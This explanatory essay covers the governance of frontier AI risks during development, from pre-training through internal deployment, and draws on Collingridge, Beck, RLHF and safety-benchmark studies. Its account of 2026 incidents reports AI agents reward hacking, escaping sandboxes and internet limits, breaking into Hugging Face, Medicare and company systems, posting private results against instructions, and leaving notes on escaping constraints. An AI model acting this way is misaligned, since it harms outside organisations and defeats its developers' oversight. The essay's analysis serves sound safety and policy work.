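# Governing the catastrophic risks of frontier AI during development

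## The stages of development and how harm can arise before release

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and to the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Researchers and governments fear that these models could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, vast economic damage or lasting loss of human control. Policymakers have mostly focused on release, the point at which a company makes a model available to anyone outside it. But the most advanced systems exist first inside the companies that develop them, as Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for the research organisation Apollo Research.

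A company may train, test and use a model for months before any customer sees it. Whether anyone can reduce the risk in those months depends on what the model can access at each stage and who has access to it.

### One model from pre-training to release

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the company's computers adjust the weights until the model predicts text and other data well. This takes thousands of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months. Along the way, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint runs like a finished model, so staff can test it while training continues. Few people have any influence at this stage beyond the engineers who choose the data and run the machines, and anyone who can access the stored checkpoints. The model has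 no tools and affects nothing outside the training process.

That changes with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards success, making the behaviour that led to it more likely. In many tasks the model works as an agent, which means that it writes commands, a computer runs them, and the model reads the result and tries again. To contain the effects, OpenAI runs the commands for some of its training and testing in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers with restricted connections to the outside, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The model can now affect any computer that the sandbox fails to cut off. The staff who write the tasks and scoring rules also now shape what the model learns to do, and sometimes they teach it things they did not mean to, because the training software rewards a high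 score even when the model has not done what they intended. RL can therefore improve or damage a model's alignment, which is how far it does what its developers intend, including when nobody is observing it.

Developers evaluate models both during and after training. Testers measure what a model can do, including things that no company wants it to do for the public, such as breaking into computers. They often switch off the filters and monitoring that a released version has, so that they can find the limit of the model's ability. Some tests go further and use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Outside firms build and help to run some of the tests, so two organisations share control of the test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that these tests take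 place before release because the company does not yet know what the model is capable of. Developers therefore remove the most restraints at a time when they know little about the model.

The next stage is internal deployment, which Stix and colleagues define as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Employees use the model for real work, such as writing code and running experiments. To do this work, the model is given access to the company's code and computers, and sometimes to employees' files. An employee can use the model against targets outside the company, and the model can itself make changes inside the company.

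At release, the number of people who can use the model grows to thousands or millions. The company adds its public safeguards, including classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. It can still change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published. The stages can overlap, so a checkpoint may do internal work while RL continues on a later copy. Some models are never released.

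### Four routes to harm

A thief can steal a model's weights as soon as training produces a useful checkpoint. He can then run the model without the filters on the company's servers, and remove its refusals with some further training. Protection added only at release comes too late, because thieves may already have held a copy for months and nobody can recall it. Anthropic seems to have reasoned this way in 2026. Hindustan Times (2026) reported from the company's filing for a stock market listing that it had delayed the pre-training of a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of weights and other intellectual property.

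Insiders can misuse a model without having to steal it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes the simple case, an employee who removes a model's safety filters and uses it for a large cyberattack, or who uses it to pass its own weights to a foreign government. Stix and colleagues describe a larger case, in which a company uses its best model to speed up its own research, pulls far ahead, and accumulates power that democratic institutions neither see nor check. Unlike the first scenario, this one assumes that automated research would open a very wide lead and that outsiders would fail to notice. A rule that applies at release would not cover either case. The public version's safeguards do not constrain an employee who has a different version, and Stix and colleagues expect that some systems will only ever be used inside their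 companies.

A model may also cause harm before release by acting on other people's computers during training or testing, without any human having told it to. Writing in Transformer, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared this to a new aeroplane crashing onto people on the ground during a test flight. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked everything its models did to outsiders in tests. Testers leave these safeguards off because they would hide what the model can do, so protecting outsiders depends entirely on containing the model within the test environment.

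The last way harm can arise before release is through AI research. AI models increasingly write the code that companies use to train and monitor later models. A flawed model could distort experiments or hide inconvenient results, perhaps only as a side effect of pursuing an instruction too hard. For this kind of harm, it is less clear that checking at release would be too late. A check on the later model could still catch an inherited flaw, provided that the earlier model did not help build the check. Otherwise, the company would be relying on the work it needed to examine. The public evidence is thin. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an internally deployed OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints. If the report is right, a model has tried to influence later models, but this does not show that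 any later model read the notes or behaved differently because of them.

### The incidents of 2026

Of these routes, only a model acting on outside systems has a public record of victims. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The model was unreleased, and OpenAI places the breach in the evaluation stage, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that the agent ran without the safeguards typical of public models.

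The breach did the Australian government little harm. OpenAI told Information Age, for its article *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, that the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that a review had found no evidence of access to patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". His government was more troubled that the agent had found a way around the portal's refusal to give it certain information. OpenAI knew of the breach in August and notified the government on 10 September.

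The July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, did more damage and originated in an earlier stage. OpenAI says that during May and June it began RL runs for several research models that it did not intend to release. Many of the agents were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with one another, but they found ways to do both. One team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know how much it mattered, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed.

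From 11 to 13 July, agents in one of those evaluations compromised Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took limited private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. An internal-only OpenAI research model did most of this, although agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. A few days earlier, one of the agents had taken control of an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

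The agents were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means completing a task in an unintended way that still earns the reward. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves during the incident. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the scoring was stricter than it was. The break-in did not improve their scores.

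So a model that no customer has ever used can harm a company that had no part in the test. What else the incident shows is debatable. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can now get round technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's technical account, stressed in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious. These views are compatible, but Carreira's offers limited reassurance, because the agents did harm without malice and at least one had noted in its reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised. A catastrophe would require much more than a break-in. Either the target's failure would have to hurt very large numbers of people, or the model would have to keep its hold on systems after its developer had discovered what it was doing.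 In this case, Hugging Face lost data and credentials, and OpenAI began to stop the runs when an alert reached it on 19 July.

Outsiders are also limited in what they can check. The independent analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, covered only 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request, according to Fortune (2026). The public must rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the weeks of training in which the behaviour developed.

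OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Among 141,006 evaluation runs, it found six in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a firm that provides security tests, had left an internet connection open, although the models had been told there was none.

Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most damage, taking credentials from one company and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public registry. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose credentials the model then used. Mythos 5 had considered whether it was on the real internet but returned to its belief that everything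 was simulated. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best but rightly adds that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish a trend.

Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and it regards the incident as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The distinction hardly matters for the three organisations, but it affects the remedy, since an operational failure calls for better containment during testing and an alignment failure calls for different training. Anthropic's remarks suggest the incident involved some of each, because it also concedes that Mythos 5 should not have gone as far as it did, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

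Other developers had similar cases. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a test in May in which Google's Gemini broke into three companies. It also lists an intrusion by Meta's Muse model, disclosed on 5 August, which Meta attributed to a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular. OpenAI has described another test at Irregular in which one of its models exploited a weakness in a real website. Three developers thus had incidents in Irregular's tests, which suggests that a fault at a shared testing firm can affect much of the industry. Anthropic's listing filing, as Hindustan Times reported, also describes sessions of 10 to 34 hours in which models reached outside systems. In one session, an early version of a model gained administrator access and read an individual's personal data.

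Those incidents all occurred during evaluations, but on 20 September an agent bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the agent was working on a search task and, after a trial question, sent the chatbot 18 more. Neither report mentions damage to the chatbot's operator or to anyone else. The run failed to stop automatically, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI abandoned training of that model and paused other work on its most capable ones. It also said that its reward signal had already penalised this behaviour correctly, so correct scoring had not been enough to prevent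 it.

At least one incident has occurred during internal deployment. According to Transformer, an unreleased OpenAI model disregarded an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. No third party seems to have been harmed. OpenAI withdrew the model, built new monitoring and returned it to internal use. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity.

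Nobody has a full count of security incidents involving AI agents. The known cases are probably a minimum, and they come mostly from developers that went back and searched their own logs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by early October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Victims are poor at noticing these incidents. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact had detected nothing, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the Australian inquiry that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without his company's email.

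## Why early control of a technology is hard

Developers found most of the known incidents of 2026 by searching their records after the harm had happened. To prevent those incidents, they would have had to restrict their models before they knew what the models would do. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but people do not yet know enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

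Collingridge's example was the motor car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the changes to social life. These effects are now obvious, but few people can do much about them. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the first one, so changing it means changing them too.

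*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that a technology's effects are hard to know early because the technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only after people deploy it, scale it up and build it into economic life. This is only partly true of frontier AI. A developer can discover some dangers by testing a model before release, while it still has the only copy, but it cannot discover harms that depend on how millions of people will use the model.

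Control can also become expensive well before release. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge associated inflexible technologies with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found these features in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, prefabricated tower blocks and the American space shuttle. A pre-training run has all four, and the company spends most of the money before it has a finished model to examine. If the results are worrying, abandoning the model means writing off that money.

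Collingridge thought competition made control harder, because rivals trying to improve the same design stop looking for alternatives. Forecasts can have a similar effect. Energy planners build extra power stations in case demand grows, consumers get used to plentiful electricity, and the demand that follows seems to prove the planners right.

### Keeping decisions correctable

Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in thinking that people cannot prove a decision right in advance and can only look for errors and correct them. He therefore advised decision-makers to prefer choices that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. In the definition that Croy quotes, a decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake imposes only small costs, which they can remove quickly and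 cheaply.

Decision-makers should therefore keep more than one technical option open and prefer many small units to a few large ones. If they do not know what correcting a mistake would cost, they should choose options with low fixed costs, because they will lose less if they have to abandon them. They should also keep monitoring a technology after it is established.

For frontier AI, the advice is a reason not to publish a model's weights, which a company cannot take back, and to save checkpoints, which let engineers return to an earlier version. Experts from Chinese and foreign companies, universities and institutes give similar advice in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, they recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment. They also recommend setting, in advance, capability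 thresholds, which are levels of measured ability that trigger stated safeguards or a stop. They want operators to remain able to take over from a system, reduce its functions, restore an earlier version or shut it down.

All this costs money, and Croy doubts that Collingridge could tell anyone how much to spend. No developer can put all its resources into finding and correcting errors, and to choose a sensible amount it needs some idea of how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be. Collingridge held that nobody can have this at the start. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, for the same reason that nobody could foresee the pollution. Collingridge's answer was that people can judge how flexible a system is from the system itself, without predicting how it will interact with the world. Croy replies that flexibility is worth the cost only if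 the mistakes turn out to be serious. He adds that a less flexible approach may be just as reasonable when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS.

Croy's objection is strong against someone who claims to know nothing, but as he points out, hardly anyone knows that little. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could forecast the effects of cars. He concludes that developers should always pursue some correctable options, and that they can choose between options with more confidence as they learn. AI developers have partial knowledge. They know that their models can break out of test environments and into other people's computers, but they do not know how much worse the next case could be. This is enough to justify spending money on containment and on ways to undo a decision, though it does not settle how much to spend.

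Even a correctable decision will not be corrected if the people best placed to notice the mistake have reasons not to. Collingridge believed that experts tend to be too optimistic about the technologies they work on, and that they serve the large organisations that commission their work. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the "Kehoe" problem, after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s. Kehoe's findings came to determine the official limit for safe exposure, and the limit was wrong. When a few experts dominate a field, outsiders struggle to correct them. An unreleased AI model is an extreme case of this problem, because almost everyone who has studied it works for the company that wants to use it.

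### Hazards that science and industry manufacture

Collingridge mostly wrote about how to make better decisions, while the German sociologist Ulrich Beck focused on why modern societies keep producing dangers that their institutions cannot manage. In *Risk Society*, first published in German in 1986, Beck (1992) argued that producing wealth now systematically produces risks as well. Industrial societies used to argue mainly about how to share wealth, but as severe material need receded in rich countries, they began to argue about who should bear the hazards of nuclear power, chemicals and pollution.

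He blamed these hazards on the success of modern science and industry. A chemical plant that runs as planned can still poison a river. Businesses, scientists and engineers also make the important choices with little democratic control, reshaping society in the name of progress while parliaments deal with the consequences. That description fits frontier AI fairly well, since voters did not choose to begin any of the training runs that preceded the incidents of 2026.

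Beck's best-known phrase for the result is "organised irresponsibility", meaning that each institution has its own responsibilities but none answers for the whole. His later essay *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* traces the idea to a 1988 book in which he argued with another German sociologist, Niklas Luhmann. Luhmann saw modern society as a set of separate systems, each of which can deal with a danger only in its own terms. The economy deals in prices, the law in guilt, politics in majorities and science in truth. As Beck tells it, Luhmann concluded that a danger no system can control does not really exist for society, and that the protesters who complain about it are the disturbance. Beck accepted Luhmann's account of the separate systems but drew the opposite conclusion, that society cannot cope with the most urgent problems it creates.

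The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular over their security tests resembled this on a small scale. But the theory fits such cases only loosely, because Anthropic could later establish what each model had done and who had set up the test.

In *Risk Society and AI*, Følstad and Brandtzaeg argue that Beck's theory foreshadows AI risk, although it did not discuss digital technology. One of their reasons is that AI, like pollution, often has no clearly responsible party, because so many firms offer similar systems or build on one another's models. This argument applies better to harms after release. Before release, one company has the model and perhaps one or two contractors have access to it, so legislators could assign responsibility more easily than they can for pollution.

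### Two meanings of "reflexive"

Beck called the change he described "reflexive modernisation", and "reflexive" has two easily confused meanings. In the broad sense, a society is reflexive when its own side effects trouble it, even if nobody thinks about this. Beck distinguished this "unreflected" self-confrontation from reflexive modernisation "in the narrower sense", in which people recognise that the institutions meant to control a danger helped to produce it. He expected conflict and catastrophe, or the fear of catastrophe, to push societies from the first condition into the second.

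OpenAI faced a side effect of its own work in July 2026, when its agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. This was reflexive in the broad sense regardless of how the company responded. It would be reflexive in the narrower sense only if OpenAI also asked which of its methods, incentives and assumptions had made the break-in possible, and changed them. Beck wanted all of science to do this, and argued that scientists would have to extend the scepticism they are trained to apply to claims about the things they study to the foundations and hazards of their own work.

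In their introduction to the English edition of *Risk Society*, Scott Lash and Brian Wynne give an example of experts who failed to do so. British farm workers complained that herbicides were making them ill. The government asked its Pesticides Advisory Committee, mostly toxicologists, to investigate. The committee read the laboratory studies and found no risk. When the workers returned with a thicker file of medical cases, the committee dismissed it as anecdotal.

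After further protests the committee again concluded that the herbicide was safe, but now added that manufacturers had to produce it, and workers had to use it, under the correct conditions. The workers knew that these conditions were unrealistic. Instructions went missing, proper spraying equipment was often unavailable, protective clothing was inadequate, and farms under pressure to finish the job ignored the weather. The toxicologists may have read every study correctly, but they assumed a kind of farm that hardly existed, and they had rejected the evidence of the workers who could have told them so.

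Anthropic's tests involved a similar mistake, because the false assumption that the models were offline was itself a source of danger. In reflexive risk assessment, assessors look for such errors. They count themselves, their methods and their institutions among the sources of risk, and they revise the assessment as they learn.

### Objections to Beck

An encyclopedia entry on *reflexive modernization* reports criticism that the theory is too abstract and has no empirical foundation. Beck partly admitted this in his preface, where he described the book as projective social theory "without any methodological safeguards". He argued that he was trying to describe a society only beginning to take shape, and that representative data would mostly describe the old one. This is a fair defence of writing such a book, but it gives little reason to trust the book's predictions. Beck's theory is more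 useful for raising questions, such as who gets to define a risk and who has to live with it, than for finding out whether a given technology is dangerous.

Another objection is that people in rich countries are safer than their ancestors were. Beck, in *Living and coping with world risk society*, calls this irrelevant, because people who anticipate a disaster feel compelled to act whether or not the world is objectively safer. That may explain how societies behave, but it is a poor guide to policy, because a government cannot act on every fear and has to ask which ones are justified. Beck's claim that the consequences of global risks are incalculable is a better reply. If he is right, a good safety record is weak evidence about a rare disaster of a kind that has not happened before.

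Beck's theory was built on the experience of rich welfare states, and one essay in RCC Perspectives' *Revisiting Risk Society* (2011) examines how well it applies beyond the Global North. In his later work, Beck partly addresses this concern by distinguishing environmental damage caused by affluence, such as the hole in the ozone layer, from damage caused by poverty, such as the clearing of rainforest. He also puts more emphasis on the division between those who decide to run a risk and those who bear it. The Medicare breach is a mild example, since an American company chose to run the test and an Australian public service suffered the intrusion.

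### Turning the theory into procedures

In the 2000s and 2010s, researchers tried to turn these ideas into something that a laboratory or a funding body could do. David Guston, an American political scientist, promoted "anticipatory governance", which means building up the ability to manage a new technology while people can still manage it. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out a closely related approach in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). As Genus and Stirling summarise it, responsible innovation has four parts:

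- Anticipation: researchers explore what might happen, including effects they do not intend, without claiming to predict what will.
- Reflection: they examine their own purposes, motives and assumptions.
- Deliberation: they invite members of the public and other interested groups to comment, and listen to them.
- Responsiveness: they use what they have learned to change the direction or pace of the work.

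These are attempts to get round Collingridge's dilemma. Anticipation should provide some knowledge earlier, and responsiveness should keep it easy to change course. The idea of reflection draws heavily on Beck. But the list leaves a lot open. Owen, Stilgoe, Guston and colleagues, who drew it up, concede in their chapter *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* that responsible innovation "lacks definition and clarity, both in concept and practice".

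Funding bodies adopted the language of responsible innovation. The European Union made it a theme across Horizon 2020, its main research programme, and American agencies used related ideas in nanotechnology. It is harder to show that scientists did different research as a result.

The best-known case is SPICE, a British project on cooling the climate by putting particles into the upper atmosphere. Its scientists wanted to test the equipment by pumping water up a long hose to a balloon. The research councils made the trial conditional on a review by an independent panel, which used criteria drawn from responsible innovation. The panel asked for more work on the trial's social and ethical implications, the councils postponed it, and the project's leader eventually cancelled it. A dispute over a patent application also contributed to the cancellation. The panel was still able to affect the trial's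 timing because the scientists needed its approval before they went ahead.

Many other public engagement exercises had no such power. Genus and Stirling report criticism that public engagement remained marginal while funders and companies made the important commitments elsewhere, often earlier. They also worry that institutions use responsible innovation to decide how to carry out a plan they have already chosen, without asking whether to choose a different one. Collingridge's proposal that affected groups share power, each with a veto, is of limited help because he did not explain how to decide who is affected or how weaker groups could use their veto effectively.

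### When it pays to wait

Whether to control a technology early or wait for more evidence depends partly on numbers. The figures in this illustration are invented.

Suppose a technology has a 0.1 probability of being dangerous and would cause a loss of 1,000 if it were. Without controls, the expected loss is 100. Early controls add a loss of 30 whether or not the technology is dangerous, and avert 80 per cent of the loss a dangerous technology would cause. The remaining expected loss from danger is 0.1 × 200 = 20, so the expected total is 50.

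Now suppose that people wait, and that they learn whether the technology is dangerous before the harm occurs. Late controls cost more, at 60, but people pay for them only if the technology is dangerous, so their expected cost is 6. If late controls avert a share *r* of the loss, the expected total is 6 + 100 × (1 − *r*), or 106 − 100*r*. Waiting is better only if this total is below 50, which means late controls must avert more than 56 per cent of the loss. They can be somewhat less effective than early controls and still be the better choice, because nine times out of ten people don't have to pay for them.

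The answer also depends on the probability of danger. If it were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the expected total would be 32 with early controls and 10 with doing nothing. Early controls beat doing nothing only when the probability is above 0.0375. This illustrates Croy's objection that anyone who recommends early control is relying on a forecast, even if it is a rough one.

Irreversible harm matters because it lowers *r*. Once a thief has a model's weights, for example, late controls against the theft avert almost no harm, so the early controls in the illustration are clearly better.

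The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed choices of this kind in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered an owner who can develop land now or preserve it and perhaps develop it later, but who cannot restore the original landscape after developing it. If the owner expects to learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it has additional value because the owner can still act on the new information. Someone who compares only today's estimates of the average costs and benefits will overlook this value and develop too readily. The argument holds even for an owner who does not mind taking risks.

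Using the same invented figures, suppose a company keeps its model on its own servers, where late controls would avert 80 per cent of the loss. The expected total from waiting is 26. If the company publishes the weights instead, and no late control works, the expected loss is 100. Being able to act on later news is therefore worth 74 in this example.

Arrow and Fisher's argument does not always favour restriction. A pause that a company can lift keeps its choices open, but a ban that breaks up a research team may be hard to undo. The illustration also leaves out the benefits of the technology. If early controls delay a medicine, the deaths of patients in the meantime are also irreversible.

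The value of waiting depends on learning something, and the illustration has so far assumed that waiting always reveals the danger in time. If it only sometimes does, then in the other cases nobody applies late controls and the whole loss occurs. For waiting to still be worthwhile, late controls have to work better in the cases where they are used.

| Chance that waiting reveals the danger in time | Share of the loss that late controls must avert for waiting to win |
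|---|---|
| 100% | More than 56% |
| 80% | More than 68.5% |
| 60% | More than about 89% |
| 50% | Waiting cannot win |

Below a chance of about 53 per cent, waiting loses even if late controls work perfectly.

The 2026 incidents give some reason to think that the chance of recognising a danger in time can be low. At OpenAI, one team noticed some of the agents' behaviour weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the leaders who needed to know how serious it was were unaware. A period without incidents can also mislead, because a model may not have had the opportunity to cause trouble. What testers learn about one model may not hold for its successor. A developer will learn more by testing than by waiting, but it has to contain the tests, since most of the known incidents happened during testing.

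## How research both creates hazards and removes them

Collingridge described decision-makers who know too little about a technology at first and learn more with time. In AI, the research they learn from also changes the technology. A method that makes a model easier to control may also make it easier to sell, and testing a model for a dangerous ability gives it a chance to use that ability. The same project often both creates hazards and removes them, so it is hard to slow down one kind of research while speeding up the other.

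### A safety method that made models useful

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements when nobody can write a formula for what they want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave two reasons for developing it. One was safety, since a system that maximises a badly chosen reward may do something its designers never wanted. The other was that many useful tasks are hard to specify, and solving this would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL".

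Their method runs as a loop. A model attempts a task, such as moving a simulated robot. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. From many such choices a second model, the reward predictor, learns to estimate how much a person would like any given clip. Ordinary RL then adjusts the first model to earn a high predicted reward, and the person compares new clips. To connect choices with rewards, the researchers assumed that

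P(person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards for the two clips. If these are 2 and 1, the person should choose the first clip about 73 per cent of the time. When the person chooses the second instead, the training software lowers the predicted reward for the first and raises it for the second. With about an hour of this feedback, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, although it was unclear how anyone could have written a reward for one.

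Developers later applied RLHF to language models. After pre-training alone, a model often behaves erratically and follows instructions badly. As *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains, training it on human feedback for helpfulness also makes it more usable, at moderate cost, and RLHF has become a default part of training many language models. The commercial benefit only requires that customers like the answers, but the safety benefit depends on people recognising good behaviour, which gets harder as models do work that people struggle to check.

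Estimates of how much RLHF sped up AI are guesses. One commenter on the online post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and guessed that ChatGPT had the effect of $10 billion in extra investment. Another replied that this was only 2 to 5 per cent of the first commenter's estimate of total AI investment, and might bring very advanced AI forward by a week or two. The first commenter thought this money would do three to five times as much to speed up advanced AI as other investment, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had intensified the race between companies far more than these figures suggest.

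They also disagreed about what would have happened without RLHF. The second commenter thought that training on examples of good conversations would have produced much the same excitement. The first argued that Microsoft's early Bing chatbot was unruly because it had probably been trained without RLHF, but this relied on an outsider's guess about its training. If other companies would soon have adopted RLHF anyway, the safety researchers only made that happen sooner. That still counts, as one participant argued, because most of what any scientist does is make things happen sooner.

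Neither side estimated how much RLHF had improved safety, so it is hard to judge whether the benefit justified bringing very advanced AI forward by a week or two. The acceleration would be justified if RLHF made models much easier to control, but not if it mainly taught them to sound agreeable.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to make part of this question measurable. Researchers usually show progress using benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. If a bigger model automatically scores better on a "safety" benchmark, a company can present an ordinary capability gain as safety progress, which they call safetywashing.

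They first gave each model a capability score by combining its results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, using weights that best captured how the models differed. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Identical rankings give a correlation of 100 per cent, unrelated ones about zero, and reversed ones −100 per cent. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, and the researchers treated anything below 40 per cent as low.

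| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common human misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
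| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on the others, because scores on the first kind will rise anyway as developers build stronger models. The negative correlations are more worrying, because more capable models in this sample were more sycophantic and had more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

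Changing the scoring rule can turn a safety test into a capability test. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, adds calibration error to a term that shrinks as confident answers become more accurate. Suppose two models are perfectly calibrated, but one is right 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. Calculated this way, their scores are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Lower is better, so the more accurate model scores better even though both are equally well calibrated. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5 per cent between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 20.1 per cent when they measured calibration error alone.

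A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's online summary, objected that such correlations reflect the history of AI development more than the benchmarks themselves. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the two could rise together even if neither caused the other. Choosing different models could also change the result. One of the researchers largely agreed but defended the correlations as a starting point for asking which problems will persist as models grow.

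Later work supports the objection. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied four benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model reads records of agents at work and labels them safe or unsafe. The correlation between R-Judge scores and a test of general knowledge was 71 per cent when safe and unsafe records had equal weight, but 16 per cent when the score counted only how often a model recognised a safe record. With their first nine models, the correlation for safe records alone had been 85 per cent. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, not many more than the 20 behind Wang's result, so their exact percentages deserve caution too. R-Judge's headline score is also flawed, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored.

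Safety benchmarks also may not measure what they are supposed to. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. One popular test of social bias agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, yet it is often the only bias test that companies report for new models. A developer with dozens of safety benchmarks to choose from can honestly report a good score that is little evidence of safety.

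These studies all examine tests rather than research methods. They can show that a claim of safety progress is empty, but not whether a method such as RLHF was worth developing. To find that out, someone would have to apply the method to one model and measure its effect on both safety and capability.

### When the measurement causes the harm

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in a test of cyber ability. Much of what makes such a test informative also makes it dangerous. To find the limit of a model's skill, testers set hard tasks, switch off the model's refusals, and give it tools and many attempts. A model that escapes the test environment is therefore well equipped to do damage.

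Abandoning these tests would not remove the danger. A model that can break into a company during a test could probably do so for a customer, and without the test the developer would find out later. Testers therefore have to weigh the harm a test might cause against the harm its results might prevent, and pay for containment accordingly.

Pre-release audits may also test for the wrong thing. Anthropic reported that its auditing had not warned it of misalignment as severe as its cybersecurity incidents revealed. It has since added a hacking exercise that is deliberately misconfigured so that no solution exists within the rules. A well-behaved model should give up, and one that succeeds must have gone somewhere it was told not to go. Because the exercise recreates the kind of situation that can lead to a break-in, its safety depends on how well the model is contained.

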